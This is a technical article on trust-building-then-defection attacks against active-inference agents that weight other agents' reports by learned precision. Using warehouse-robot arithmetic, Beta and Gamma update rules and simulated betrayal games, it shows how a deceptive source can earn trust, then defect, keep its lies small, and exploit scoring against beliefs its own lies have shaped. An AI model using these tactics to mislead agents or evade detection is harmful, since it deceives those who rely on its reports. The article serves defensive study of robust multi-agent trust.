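# Trust-building-then-defection attacks on agents that learn how precise others' reports are

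## How agents weight one another's reports

A trust-building-then-defection attack deceives an agent that decides how much to trust a source from the source's record. Suppose a warehouse robot, the receiver, needs to know where a crate stands along a corridor. Its own sensor gives only a rough answer, and a second robot, the source, radios in an estimate. The source reports accurately fifty times, and each time the receiver later finds the crate about where the source reported it. After these fifty reports, the receiver relies more on the source than on its own sensor. The source then defects, which means that it starts to report falsely on purpose. Its fifty-first report is wrong by four metres, and the receiver drives to the wrong place. Researchers who study online rating systems call the same pattern a camouflage attack.

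The attack matters for a family of proposed AI agents built on active inference, a theory of perception and action. An active-inference agent keeps a probabilistic model of the world, updates it to fit its observations, and picks actions by their expected free energy, a score that combines how much the agent expects to learn from an action with how well it expects the outcome to match its preferences. Several research groups want such agents to share their beliefs, and some would let each receiver learn how much weight to give each source. A learned weight protects a receiver from careless sources, but an attacker can try to raise its own weight by reporting accurately before it starts lying.

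### A report as an observation

An active-inference agent has a generative model, which is a joint probability distribution over the hidden states of the world and the observations they cause. The model contains a prior, which is the agent's belief about the states before it looks, and a likelihood, which is the probability of each observation given each state. Bayes' theorem combines the two into a posterior, the belief after looking. *Decision-Making in Repeated Games*, a 2025 review, describes this step as updating prior beliefs, weighted by uncertainty. The exact calculation is infeasible in most realistic models, so the agent approximates it by minimising a quantity called variational free energy. The example below is simple enough to solve exactly.

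A prediction error is the gap between what the agent observed and what its model predicted. How far the error should move the agent's belief depends on the error's precision, which is the inverse of its variance. *Predictive Coding* (2021) reviews the theory of brain function from which active inference takes much of its machinery. It describes precisions as multiplying the prediction errors, so an error on a precise signal counts for much more than the same error on a noisy one.

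This scheme can also handle another agent's reports if the designer gives the receiver an extra observation channel beside its ordinary sensors, as *Belief sharing* (Çatal, Van de Maele and colleagues, 2024) describes. What arrives on this channel is generated from the other agent's beliefs, not by the environment. Any channel of this kind is a social channel. The receiver needs a likelihood for it, just as it needs one for a camera, and the precision of that likelihood determines how much the receiver believes the source.

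In the warehouse, suppose that the receiver's own belief puts the crate at 0 with a precision of 1, which means a standard deviation of one metre. The source reports 4. From the source's record the receiver has given its reports a precision of 9, which corresponds to a typical error of a third of a metre. With Gaussian beliefs the posterior is the average of the two positions, each weighted by its precision:

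(1 × 0 + 9 × 4) / (1 + 9) = 3.6

The agent gets the same result by multiplying the prediction error, 4, by a learning rate of nine tenths and adding the product to its old estimate. If the source had been a stranger whose reports had a precision of 1, the learning rate would have been one half and the new belief 2.

A lie from a trusted sender moves the receiver further from the truth than a stranger's lie does, and it also leaves the receiver much more confident, because precisions add. After the trusted report, the receiver's belief has a precision of 10, or a standard deviation of about 0.32 metres, and the crate's true position is more than eleven standard deviations from that belief. After the stranger's report, it is fewer than three standard deviations away. With the precision fixed at 9, the receiver gives a report the same weight however extreme it is, so a report of 40 would move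 the belief to 36. To discount outlandish reports, the receiver would need some further mechanism.

### Proposals for agents that share beliefs

*Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (Friston, Ramstead and colleagues, 2022) gave the broadest statement of the plan. This white paper, written largely at the VERSES AI Research Lab, describes a network in which people and machines pool what they know, so that an agent learns as much about the world from others' reports as from its own observations. Its example is an elephant in a dark room. Six people who can tell each other what they feel will identify the animal much sooner than one person alone, provided that they share notions such as "trunk" and "leg".

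The messages in such a network carry parameters of probability distributions, which give a measure of the sender's uncertainty. Friston and colleagues also require each message to include its origin and the part of the shared model it concerns. They want the origin for spatial addressing, but a defence against liars would also need it, because a receiver cannot keep a record for a source it cannot identify.

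In the white paper, each agent selects the messages with the greatest expected information gain. In the warehouse example, the gain is half the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new precision to the old, which is 1.15 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of information) for the trusted source and 0.35 for the stranger. A receiver with time for only one message would choose the trusted source's, so an attacker who builds up a record gains attention as well as weight. This follows from the arithmetic. The white paper does not discuss it, though it calls in general terms for safeguards against abuses of power.

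Friston, Parr and colleagues (2024) simulated part of the plan in *Federated inference and belief sharing*. Three agents sit back to back, each seeing about a third of the horizon, while a figure that may be friend or foe circles them through nine possible locations. Each agent broadcasts its beliefs about where the figure is, how close it is and whether it is friendly. One agent did not see the figure until the fifth time step and, without communication, formed no precise belief before then. With communication, it had settled on the location by the third step.

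The simplest way to combine the agents' beliefs would be for each agent to add the others' log probabilities directly to its own. Friston and colleagues object that agents connected this way would no longer count as separate individuals, so in their model each agent expresses its beliefs as sounds that the others hear and interpret. They show that when every agent uses the same mapping from beliefs to sounds, this gives the same result as adding the log probabilities directly.

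In that sum, the sender sets its own weight by how precise a belief it broadcasts. Vague beliefs have little effect on the listeners, and precise ones dominate. The listeners receive a mixture of all the speakers' reports and hold no separate weight for each speaker. Suppose that a listener's own evidence favours the left by 4 to 1 and that a single sender broadcasts odds of 99 to 1 for the right. Adding log probabilities means multiplying odds, so the listener ends up favouring the right by about 25 to 1. A liar in this network wouldn't need to build a track record first, because broadcasting certainty would be enough. The sentinels don't face this problem, because they all report what they believe.

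A scheme published in September 2026 has the same opening, in a more exact form. Wu, Imani and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Fusion and Coordinated Exploration in Multi-Robot Active Inference*, start from a bookkeeping error. Robots that began with a common belief and then multiply their updated beliefs together count the common part once per robot, and their confidence balloons whatever the data. The remedy is for each robot to send only its evidence increment, the change that its new data made to the parameters of the belief. Every robot then computes

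new shared parameter = old shared parameter + sum of all the increments

This provably equals the belief that a central computer would reach with everyone's data. The proof assumes that the robots started from a common prior, that their data are independent given the state of the environment, and that the beliefs belong to a mathematical family in which updating amounts to addition.

A receiver in this scheme needs neither the sender's raw data nor a model of the sender's sensors. This keeps messages small but leaves the receiver with nothing to check them against. In the Gaussian case, an increment consists of a precision and that precision multiplied by a position. If a robot's first message gives a precision of 9 and a product of 36, a receiver at 0 with precision 1 moves to 3.6. Wu and colleagues also prove that the shared belief stays a proper probability distribution when messages arrive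 late or not at all, but the proof relies on the data behind each increment, and an invented increment has none. Their robots also announce the evidence they expect to gather, so that teammates will explore elsewhere. A false announcement could therefore make unexplored ground look covered.

The theorem concerns teams that cooperate, so none of this is a fault in it. If receivers fuse updates as sent, a liar can attack immediately. If each receiver learns a precision for each source, a lie from an unfamiliar source moves the belief to 2 or less. An attacker who wants to move it to 3.6 must first build trust by sending fifty good reports, which are useful to the receiver until the attacker defects.

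### Trust as precision

*Trust as Predictive Precision*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, gives the clearest account of such a weight. Its agents exchange noisy messages about the world, and each learns a precision for the messages it receives from another. The precision is directed, so a pupil and a teacher can give each other different weights. The agents learn it by minimising expected log loss, where log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the receiver had assigned to the message that arrived.

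When errors are Gaussian, that penalty produces sensible weights. A report with error e that is assigned precision π has a loss of ½(π × e² − ln π), plus a constant. Setting π too high makes the first term large whenever the source errs, while setting it too low makes −ln π large. The average loss is smallest when π equals one divided by the mean squared error, so a source whose errors are typically a third of a metre gets a precision of 9.

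In this account, trust is the calibrated precision of a source's messages, after the receiver allows for noise that the source cannot remove and for differences in how the two agents represent the world. The paper derives several familiar social patterns from the same model, including a tendency for like-minded agents to influence each other more and a drift towards consensus. It presents the result as restricted but testable, and adds that agreement between two agents supports trust only when it comes with calibrated predictive reliability. Calibration here is an average over the source's messages, so if the source deliberately changes its behaviour, the old average no longer describes it. How quickly the receiver's estimate adjusts depends on how the receiver learns from the source's record.

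The idea that trust is a form of precision predates this definition. Schoeller, Miller and colleagues (2021) proposed it in *Trust as Extended Control* for people who work with robots. In their view, trusting a robot means having confidence in plans that depend on what the robot will do. People who trust a partner can plan far ahead before matters become uncertain, but without that trust they fall back on short plans and old habits.

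Schoeller and colleagues leave open which precision they mean. It could be the precision of beliefs about transitions, or how the partner will respond to one's actions. It could also be the precision of the likelihood, in which case an untrustworthy partner is one whose behaviour is hard to read, or of prior beliefs about which plans to consider. They suggest fitting models to people's choices and checking which of these precisions correlates with established measures of trust, but their paper is a review and reports no such test. For a source that sends reports, the relevant precision is that of the likelihood, since it sets the weight of 9 or 1 in the warehouse. Policy precision is a separate quantity that determines how sharply an agent commits to the plan its current beliefs favour. An agent can therefore give a report little weight and still act decisively on the resulting belief.

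### The predictable enemy

In their 2021 proposal, Schoeller and colleagues describe trust, at its simplest, as confidence that something will behave in beneficial and predictable ways. They draw on earlier models of trust in automation, which likewise treat trust as a combination of ability and benevolence. Precision covers how predictable the behavior is, but it is much less clear that it covers whether the behavior is beneficial. Since an enemy can also be predictable, this gap is the starting point for the main objection to equating trust with precision.

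Shah and Pashea (2026), in *Partner-Specific Affective Precision in Social Active Inference*, use a simulation to show the gap between how predictable a partner is and how much the agent gains from them. Their agent plays an investment game with four scripted partners. The game triples whatever the agent invests. A partner who cooperates returns half of the tripled sum, or 1.5 times the investment, and a partner who defects returns nothing. The agent tracks a separate precision for each partner, which is its confidence in its predictions of that partner. Precision rises when the partner does what the agent predicted, whether or not the agent profits. Across the simulated games, the precision for a partner correlated at −0.660 with how surprising that partner's responses were, but at only 0.094 with the agent's payoff, and the confidence interval for the payoff correlation included zero.

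The correlation with surprise is partly built in, because surprise drives the update, so it mainly confirms that the mechanism works as designed. That design can raise confidence more for a hostile partner than for a neutral one. In the game, a hostile "exploiter" cooperates 10% of the time and a neutral "cooperator" 80% of the time. For an agent that already knows which is which, the average boost to confidence per round, in units of the model's gain setting, is 0.37 for the exploiter, who nearly always keeps the money. This is about twice the 0.19 for the cooperator, who usually shares it.

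In that game the agent's confidence does no harm, because the agent correctly expects the exploiter to keep the money and can decline to invest. Shah and Pashea model policy precision, not the weight of reports, so their numbers do not apply to the warehouse. The principle does, and a defender of precision can even use it as support. If a hostile source always reported the crate four metres too far along, a receiver that had learned the offset could subtract it and use the report. Only accuracy, not goodwill, seems to matter for weighting reports.

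Weighting a source by its past accuracy is sound as long as its future errors come from the same process as its past ones. A patient attacker breaks that condition by reporting accurately only while accuracy serves it. After fifty reports, its record may still be identical to an honest source's, so any rule that computes the weight from the record alone must give both the same weight.

Giving the receiver an explicit belief about a source's motives does not help by itself. Suppose the receiver starts out believing that there is one patient attacker for every ninety-nine honest sources. If a source then sends fifty accurate reports, Bayes' theorem leaves the odds at 99 to 1, because both kinds would have sent them. The record rules out only careless sources and clumsy liars. To do better against a patient attacker, the receiver needs evidence from outside the record, or a prior expectation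 that a source which has been accurate so far may stop being accurate.

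## How a record of accuracy becomes influence that outlasts it

A receiver that weights sources by their records needs a rule for turning past errors into a weight. Bayesian statistics offers two simple ones. Beta counting tracks how often a source was right, and the Gamma rule estimates the precision of its reports from the size of its errors. Both treat the source's reliability as a fixed number that the receiver gradually discovers. The calculations below also assume that the receiver learns the truth after each report and scores the source against it.

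### Counting accurate and false reports

Suppose the crate can be in one of two bays, left or right, so that each report is either accurate or false. The receiver doesn't know how often the source is right. It represents this uncertainty with a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over the numbers from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two counts. A receiver with no information starts from Beta(1,1), which makes every possible accuracy equally likely. It then adds one to the first count for each accurate report and one to the second for each false report. After r accurate reports and s false ones, the accuracy it expects of the next report is

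(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, built a method for rating online traders on this formula. *MiniRep* (2026), which proposes a new way to weight AI agents that debate a question, still uses it as one of the older methods for comparison. Active-inference agents can learn by the same arithmetic. Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Active inference on discrete state-spaces*, describe an agent that learns how hidden states produce observations by counting how often each state and observation occur together. When only two observations are possible, these counts are Beta counts.

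Fifty accurate reports raise the source's expected accuracy to 51/52, or 0.98. If the source then lies five times in a row, the receiver still expects an accuracy of 51/57, or 0.89. The source has to lie fifty times before the expected accuracy returns to 0.5, at which point the receiver learns nothing from its reports.

The estimate falls slowly because the learning rate shrinks as the counts grow. The first report from a new source moves the estimate by 1/3 of the prediction error, while the fifty-first moves it by only 1/53, whether that report is accurate or a lie.

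Suppose the receiver's own sensor always favours the correct bay by 4 to 1, and the source names the other bay. The source's expected accuracy is 51/52, so its report carries odds of 51 to 1, and the receiver ends up favouring the wrong bay by almost 13 to 1. Each lie then adds one to the second count, so the odds fall to 51 to 2, 51 to 3 and so on. The twelfth lie still carries odds of 4.25 to 1, just enough to outweigh the sensor. The fifty accurate reports therefore let the source deceive this receiver twelve times in a row, even though the receiver discovers every lie.

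A cut-off doesn't remove the problem. A receiver that drops any source whose expected accuracy falls below 0.8 would drop this one after its twelfth lie. But a source that mixes lies with accurate reports can stay above the cut-off indefinitely, because four accurate reports offset each additional lie. Partial credit also lets a source shade the truth. In the version of Beta counting that *MiniRep* uses, an answer of quality 0.9 adds 0.9 to the first count and 0.1 to the second. A source could distort every answer by that much and keep an expected accuracy close to 0.9.

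All of this follows from assuming that each source has a fixed probability of success, which is why ElSalamouny et al. (2009) call the Beta model static. For such a source, the slow response is correct, since fifty successes and five failures do point to an accuracy of about nine in ten. The counts also ignore order, so five errors scattered among fifty-five reports produce the same estimate as five errors in a row at the end, although only the second pattern looks like a defection.

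Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge the limitation for active inference in general. Their agent can only add to its counts, so it grows steadily more confident in what it has learned, which they describe as fine "as long as the structure of the environment remains relatively constant". *Active inference: demystified and compared* (2019) simulated a small artificial world in which the reward moved after a number of episodes. Agents that had to unlearn the old location and then learn the new one did poorly, while an agent whose model already included the possibility of a switch recovered after a single episode. The simulation involved no deception, but the agents that did poorly faced the same task as a receiver whose source has defected.

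Fraudsters exploited such records before active-inference agents existed. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, earned partly by praising each other and partly through honest sales. The buyer grew suspicious just before paying, and the sale fell through. Jøsang and Ismail concluded that a trader can exploit a good reputation for a large gain in a single fraudulent transaction. They also proposed giving feedback less weight as it ages, an early example of an update rule that can limit this kind of betrayal.

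### Learning precision from the size of errors

Beta counting treats a report that is ten centimetres out in the same way as one that is ten metres out, unless the designer adds partial credit. When reports are positions along a corridor, the receiver can learn their precision directly from the errors. Baioumy, Pezzato and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Stochastic Fault-tolerant Control using Precision Learning and Active Inference*, set out a rule for doing this with a robot's sensors. The receiver represents its uncertainty about the precision with a Gamma distribution, which covers the positive numbers and has two parameters, a and b. After an error e, the update is

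a → a + ½  
b → b + e²/2

and the mean precision is a/b. The first parameter grows with every report, while the second grows with the squared error.

A source slightly more accurate than the robot in the earlier example might have an error variance of 0.04, and hence a typical error of 0.2 metres. The receiver starts from Gamma(1,1), which gives a stranger a mean precision of 1. After fifty reports, a is 26 and b is 2, so the mean precision is 13. This is well short of the source's true precision of 25, because the cautious starting value of 1 still accounts for half of b.

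If the source now sends a report wrong by 2 metres, b doubles to 4 and the mean precision drops to 6.6. The source had that precision after about fifteen honest reports, so the lie undoes the gain from the other thirty-five. A lie of half a metre lowers the precision only to 12.5, undoing the gain from about four honest reports. The receiver has little reason to react more strongly, because it estimates that an honest source would make an error at least that large about once in thirteen reports.

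A longer record makes a source more resilient under both rules:

| Honest reports before the first lie | Lies that outweigh a 4-to-1 sensor (Beta) | Lies until expected accuracy is 0.5 (Beta) | Mean precision before lying (Gamma) | Mean precision after one 2-metre lie (Gamma) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 10 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 12 | 50 | 13.0 | 6.6 |
| 200 | 50 | 200 | 20.2 | 14.5 |

The agent still assigns a higher precision to a source that has just lied by 2 metres after 200 honest reports than to one that has made 50 honest reports and never lied.

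The Gamma rule does protect the receiver against large lies better than Beta counting, because the penalty to the source rises with the square of the error. Suppose the source in the original warehouse attack repeats its four-metre lie, and the receiver's own estimate is correct and has a precision of 1. The first lie moves the receiver's belief by 3.7 metres, the second by 2.9 and the third by 2.4. After the fourth, the receiver assigns the source a lower precision than it would assign a stranger. Under Beta counting, this would take fifty lies.

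Small lies can continue for much longer. If every report is wrong by half a metre, the learned precision falls towards 4, which is one divided by the squared error, and never goes below it. The first lie moves the belief by 46 centimetres, and after thousands of lies each new one still moves it by 40. For a steady lie of size e, the eventual displacement in this example is e / (1 + e²). The maximum is half a metre per report, reached when the lie is one metre, the standard deviation of the receiver's own estimate. A steady lie of four metres eventually moves the belief by only 24 centimetres. A receiver that also learned the average error could subtract a constant offset, but the source could prevent this by varying the direction of its lies.

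Baioumy and colleagues tested the general idea on a simulated robot arm. They used a simpler method than the Gamma rule, which they propose as an improvement on it. Eight seconds into a run, the sensor on one joint froze and kept reporting the same position. Without precision learning, the arm combined the frozen reading with a working camera's and settled in the wrong place. With precision learning, the frozen sensor gradually lost its weight and the arm reached its target. The mean squared error in the arm's belief about the faulty joint fell from 0.0036 to 0.000054.

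An older method, which cuts a sensor off once its errors cross a threshold, did about nine times better still, with an error of 0.000006. It needed data and a model of the robot to set the threshold in advance, and precision learning needed neither. But precision learning raises no alarm when it lowers a sensor's weight, so an operator would not know anything had gone wrong. A frozen sensor is an easier case than a liar because it disagrees with the camera whenever the arm moves away from the frozen position. A liar can choose the size of its errors, and the arithmetic above suggests it would keep them small if it wanted to go on lying for long.

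### The weight of a report and commitment to a plan

The Gamma rule estimates the precision of a source's reports, but the most relevant simulation of betrayal concerns policy precision, which is how sharply an agent commits to a plan. Parr and Friston (2017), in *Uncertainty, epistemics and active inference*, give each kind of precision its own symbol. Sensory precision, ζ, is how reliably a hidden state produces the matching observation. For a social channel, this is the learned precision of the source's reports. Transition precision, ω, is how predictably the hidden states change. Its inverse is volatility, which the fixed-source rules leave out. Policy precision has the symbol γ.

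In a simulation of eye movements, Parr and Friston show that sensory precision affects where an agent looks as well as what it believes. The simulated agent looked less often at a location whose signals it considered imprecise, because it expected to learn little there. For the same reason, an agent that trusts a source will consult it more often, as well as give its reports more weight.

Policy precision, γ, enters at a later step. The agent scores each plan by its expected free energy, where lower is better, and multiplies the scores by γ before converting them into probabilities. Suppose the warehouse robot can either drive straight to the reported position or check a nearby shelf first, and driving straight scores better by one unit. With γ at 1, the robot has a 73% chance of driving straight. Doubling γ raises this to 88% and halving it lowers it to 62%, without changing the robot's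 belief about the crate.

A false report can therefore do harm by first changing the agent's belief and then leading it to act on that belief without hedging. An agent that lowered its policy precision after surprising reports could limit the damage from its actions, even if it still believed the source.

### A simulated betrayal

Shah and Pashea studied the second step. Their investment game, described earlier, includes an abrupt betrayal, which makes it the closest existing test of what happens to an active-inference agent's confidence when a partner changes.

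Each of the four scripted partners has a type (cooperator, reciprocator, exploiter or random) and a stance towards the agent (trusting, neutral or hostile). Together these set the probability that the partner cooperates. The agent has to infer both from what the partner does. In each round of the betrayal runs, it picks a partner and invests between 0 and 5 units of its endowment of 10. It plans four rounds ahead, so it compares 5,184 combinations of partner and investment plan.

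The confidence tracker works alongside this model and keeps a separate estimate for each partner. When a partner responds, the agent divides the probability it had given that response by 50%, the probability of a coin toss. It then multiplies the logarithm of the result by a gain, which is 3 by default. An agent that expected cooperation with a probability of 70% receives a boost of 1.0 if the partner cooperates and a penalty of 1.5 if it defects. The agent adjusts its confidence before it updates its beliefs about the partner.

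In this design, confidence can't build up without limit. The tracker spreads its probability over five levels, and the resulting policy precision stays between half and twice the baseline. In each round, some probability also moves from each level to its neighbours, so old evidence fades. Extra rounds of good behaviour soon stop making a difference to this tracker, whereas a Beta counter with 200 accurate reports is much harder to shift than one with 50.

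Shah and Pashea tested a version of the agent whose tracker updated its confidence estimates without affecting the choice of plan. The estimates moved about as much as when the tracker was connected. Connecting the tracker made the agent more decisive, lowering its policy entropy by 0.770 nats. Policy entropy measures how widely the agent spreads its choice over the available plans. In the same runs without a betrayal, the tracker had no clear effect on which types of partner the agent chose, and the gain in payoff of 36.5 over 200 rounds had a confidence interval that included zero. A tracker that pooled the evidence from all four partners followed each partner's predictability less closely, with a correlation of −0.454 instead of −0.660.

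The main betrayal experiment lasted 120 rounds, and Shah and Pashea repeated it with 30 random seeds. One partner, an exploiter, began with a trusting stance and cooperated 70% of the time. At round 31 the simulation switched its stance to hostile, which reduced its cooperation to 10%. Compared with a control agent that had no tracker, the agent with the tracker had:

- policy entropy lower by 2.149 nats (95% confidence interval 1.895 to 2.379), roughly as if it were choosing among a ninth as many plans
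- a share of correct guesses about both type and stance that was higher by 0.158 (0.084 to 0.226)
- a total payoff higher by 58.2 (37.5 to 82.3)

The tracker does not alter how the agent updates its beliefs, so Shah and Pashea attribute the improvement in accuracy to the agent's choice of partners, which changed the evidence it saw. Their main conclusion is a warning that confidence gained from a predictable past can continue to shape behaviour after a relationship has changed, and that the agent cannot infer that its confidence is out of date. They suggest adding an estimate of volatility or some other way to detect change.

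### Did the lag do any harm?

The tracker inevitably lags somewhat because it smooths confidence from round to round, but the results don't show that this hurt the agent. The agent with the tracker earned about half a unit more per round than the control, in a game where investing nothing pays 10. That figure covers all 120 rounds, so it could hide a short loss just after round 31. Shah and Pashea also plot the agent's behaviour over time, but in blocks of ten rounds, which are too coarse to measure a detection delay of a few rounds.

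This is also hard to treat as misplaced trust, because the partner had given the agent little reason for confidence before the switch. At a cooperation rate of 70%, an agent that knows the rate gains only 0.08 in confidence per round on average, compared with 0.37 for a hostile exploiter. The switch should lower confidence while the agent still expects cooperation but keeps seeing defections. Once the agent recognises the new stance, its confidence should rise above the old level if the partner stays hostile.

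The partner wasn't very profitable before the switch either. Cooperation returns 1.5 times the investment, so investing is profitable only if the partner cooperates more than two thirds of the time. At 70%, the maximum investment earns 0.25 units more on average than investing nothing. A trust-building attacker would do better to resemble the trusting cooperator in the same game, which cooperates 95% of the time and earns the agent about 2.1 extra units per round.

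The agent's model also affects how hard the switch is to recognise. In the betrayal runs, Shah and Pashea set the probability that a partner changes type to zero. This causes no difficulty in the main experiment, because the partner remains an exploiter and changes only its stance. The model allows stances to change, with probabilities that depend on the agent's investment. An agent that invests nothing expects a 40% chance that a trusting partner will turn hostile in the next round. That chance falls to 8% if the agent invests 4 units, and to zero at the maximum of 5. An agent that has invested everything therefore regards the sudden switch that actually happened as impossible, though it can still reach the right answer by way of the neutral stance.

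The remaining betrayal experiments are a harder test because the partner's type changes along with its stance, from trusting cooperator to hostile exploiter at round 81. The agent's model assumes that a partner's type never changes, so the agent can correct its belief about the type only by accumulating enough new evidence to outweigh the old. A rough calculation from the game's cooperation rates, comparing only these two types and treating the stance as known, gives about 0.20 nats of evidence for "cooperator" per friendly encounter and 0.45 nats for "exploiter" per hostile one. Undoing ten friendly encounters therefore takes four or five hostile ones, and undoing forty takes about eighteen. A receiver that uses Beta counts has the same weakness, but here it lies in the agent's belief about the partner's type, which letting confidence fade faster would not correct.

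The simulation also differs from the warehouse attack because its partners only cooperate or defect. They send no reports about the world, so the agent has no learned estimate of report precision for them to exploit. They don't time their betrayals either, since the simulation switches them at a fixed round however confident the agent is. Eckert, Kirchner and colleagues (2026), in *Code and data for "An Active Inference Model of Trust Game Behavior"*, released software that fits an active-inference model to people's choices in the same kind of game and compares it with simpler learning rules. This project also concerns how people deal with a partner in an exchange, not how they weight a source's reports.

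### Gain, starting confidence and repair

Shah and Pashea varied the gain in the harder version of the betrayal, with 200 rounds and 20 seeds per setting. As the gain rose from 0.05 to 8, the average within-run range of inverse confidence grew steadily from 0.097 to 0.675. Payoff did not rise steadily with the gain, so an agent whose confidence reacts more strongly does not necessarily do better.

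They also combined a high or low gain with a confident or cautious starting point, which gave four profiles. The profile names refer to simulation settings, not clinical types.

| Profile | Starting confidence | Gain | Total payoff | Rounds until the agent returned to the betrayer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious-reactive | High | 3.0 | 2285.8 | 25.1 |
| Default agent | Medium | 3.0 | 2244.2 | 31.4 |
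| Hypervigilant | Low | 3.0 | 2230.7 | 21.8 |
| Naive-stubborn | High | 0.1 | 2218.0 | 15.5 |
| Avoidant-rigid | Low | 0.1 | 2166.0 | 13.8 |

Shah and Pashea define the last column, "recovery", as the time until the agent again chooses the partner at 90% of its rate before the switch. The partner is still an exploiter in these runs, so an agent that recovers quickly is returning sooner to someone who is likely to keep the money. The two profiles that returned soonest also earned the least. This is only suggestive, because there are just five averages and the column leaves out runs in which the agent never returned. But it fits the view that confidence is useful when it helps the agent act on a correct belief that a partner is hostile.

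The anxious-reactive agent earned the most and also had the highest ratio, 14.87, between the time it took to withdraw and the time it had first taken to invest heavily. The avoidant-rigid agent's ratio was only 1.47. The ratio alone is a poor measure of detection delay, because an agent that starts investing early gets a high value even if it withdraws promptly.

In the repair experiment, the partner turned hostile at round 81 and became a trusting cooperator again at round 121. Agents with a high gain returned to the partner after an average of 3.5 rounds if they had a confident starting point and 14.5 if they had a cautious one. These averages exclude a few runs in which the agent never returned. The tracker itself seems to have made little difference to forgiveness. The default agent chose the reformed partner in 58.4% of the repair rounds, compared with 58.6% for the control without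 a tracker.

These runs can't show whether trust naturally falls faster than it recovers, because Shah and Pashea built that asymmetry into the partners. A trusting partner has a 40% chance of turning hostile in one round if the agent invests nothing, while a hostile partner has a 5% chance of becoming trusting in one round if the agent invests the maximum. Both probabilities describe the partner's attitude to the agent, whereas an attacker who sends false reports exploits the agent's trust in the partner.

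## What the receiver can check after the fact

The receiver often can't find every crate and measure the error of every report, as it did in the last section's calculations. It may not learn where a crate was until ten reports later, or may have only another rough sensor to check a report against, or may never find out because a different robot collects the crate. It still has to compare each report with something to learn how precise the sender is, and a poor standard can leave its estimate of a liar's precision almost unchanged.

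### When the receiver learns the outcome

Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, use the term "outcome-based strategy" for scoring reports against known results. In their example, the makers of a new pregnancy test try it on many women, wait to see who is pregnant, and count how often the test detected a pregnancy and how often it came back positive for women who were not pregnant. These two rates determine how much weight a result deserves.

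Hahn and colleagues add that a wrong weight often does little harm. If reports are independent and the receiver is right about which answer each one supports, it will reach the truth after enough reports, even if it overrates or underrates them all. A defection breaks the second condition, because the receiver counts each lie as evidence for the wrong answer.

People can learn a source's direction as well as its reliability. Schulz, Streicher and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of mistrust*, asked 123 American adults to judge which of two policies, blue or green, was better for an imaginary planet. On each trial a news station showed how many of its five experts endorsed each policy. Participants stated their confidence and then learned the right answer. They dealt with four stations for 28 trials each:

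- a helpful station, whose experts were each right 75% of the time
- a random station, whose experts were right half the time
- an opposite station, whose experts were wrong 75% of the time
- a biased station, whose experts endorsed blue 90% of the time when blue was better and 50% of the time when green was

By the end, participants were on average reversing the opposite station's reports, and they judged almost as accurately with those reports as with the helpful station's. When only two answers are possible, a source that is reliably wrong is as informative as one that is reliably right. Participants had more trouble with the biased station, and many never noticed its bias.

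### Late and noisy checks

When outcomes arrive late, a defector can tell more lies before it loses the receiver's trust. Under the Gamma rule in the last section, the source that had sent fifty honest reports could tell four lies of four metres before its estimated precision fell below a stranger's. If the receiver learns the truth about each report only after ten more have arrived, the source can tell fourteen. Each of the first eleven moves the receiver's belief by about 3.7 metres. The source's estimated precision keeps rising during the first ten, because the receiver is still scoring its last honest reports.

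A noisy check slows the receiver's learning in both directions. Suppose the receiver can check each report only against a separate reading from its own sensor. The sensor's typical error is one metre and the source's is a third of a metre, so the average squared gap between the two is 1 + 0.11 = 1.11. A receiver that attributed the whole gap to the source would give it a precision of 0.9, no better than a stranger's. The receiver should subtract the sensor's variance of 1, but after fifty checks the average is still uncertain by about 0.22, twice the source's variance. It would need about 800 checks to estimate that variance to within half its true size.

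An attacker therefore needs much longer to earn a high precision from such a receiver, but can also hide small lies from it. A steady lie of half a metre raises the average squared gap only to 1.36, which is hard to distinguish from chance after fifty reports, whereas a lie of four metres is obvious at once.

Schulz and colleagues repeated their experiment with 111 new participants and a noisy check. Instead of the right answer, participants saw the votes of a second panel of five experts, each of whom they knew to be right 75% of the time. The majority of such a panel is right about nine times in ten, but participants still did much worse with the opposite station. In the first half of the trials they believed it often enough to score below chance, and in the second half they did little better than if they had ignored it.

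Noise in the feedback doesn't explain most of this, because an ideal Bayesian learner would have done nearly as well with the second panel as with the truth. Schulz and colleagues' fitted model suggests that participants started out assuming that stations were helpful, and assumed this more strongly when feedback was noisy. No station changed its behaviour partway through, so the experiment measures how well people identify a source that lies from the start. Schulz and colleagues suggest changing a source's quality midway as a further test.

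### How a trusted lie confirms itself

A receiver that never finds out where the crate was might score the report against its own best estimate, but the score is misleading if that estimate already includes the report. In the original warehouse example, a false report of 4 with a precision of 9 moved the receiver's correct belief from 0 to 3.6. Measured against 3.6, the false report appears to be off by 0.4 metres and the receiver's own correct evidence by 3.6 metres.

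Suppose the precision of 9 comes from fifty reports scored by the Gamma rule, so that a is 26 and b is 2.89. Scoring the lie against the truth adds 8 to b and lowers the precision to 2.4, while scoring it against the receiver's belief of 3.6 adds only 0.08 and lowers the precision to 8.93. When the source repeats its claim about the same crate, the belief moves to 3.79, the measured error shrinks to 0.21, and the precision rises to 9.03, which gives the source more influence than it had before it started lying.

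A slightly smaller lie succeeds the first time, because at a precision of 9, any lie under 3.3 metres immediately raises the receiver's estimate of the source's precision. A lie under two metres, or two standard deviations of the receiver's own estimate, raises it from any starting value. A receiver that learned its own sensor's precision in the same way would be worse off, because it would attribute the 3.6-metre error to the sensor. If it already had a record of fifty readings, its estimate of the sensor's precision would fall from 1 to about 0.8, and it would give the next lie more weight.

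The mistake is to treat the updated belief as the truth. A fuller Bayesian calculation adds the variance of that belief, here 0.1, to the squared error. Repeated four-metre lies then do lower the precision, eventually to less than a tenth, but only slowly. After ten such lies about ten different crates, the precision is still 7.0, and the next lie moves the belief by 3.5 metres.

### Keeping the report out of its own score

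The receiver can avoid the trap by scoring each report against the belief it held before the report arrived. The gap is then 4 metres. The receiver squares it to get 16, then subtracts 1 for the variance of its own estimate, leaving 15. Its estimate of the reports' precision falls to about 2.6, close to the 2.4 it would reach if it knew the truth.

This rule penalises honest sources for surprising news. If someone has moved the crate to 4 and the source reports it correctly, the source loses as much precision as the liar did, so the receiver would distrust it just when its report was most useful.

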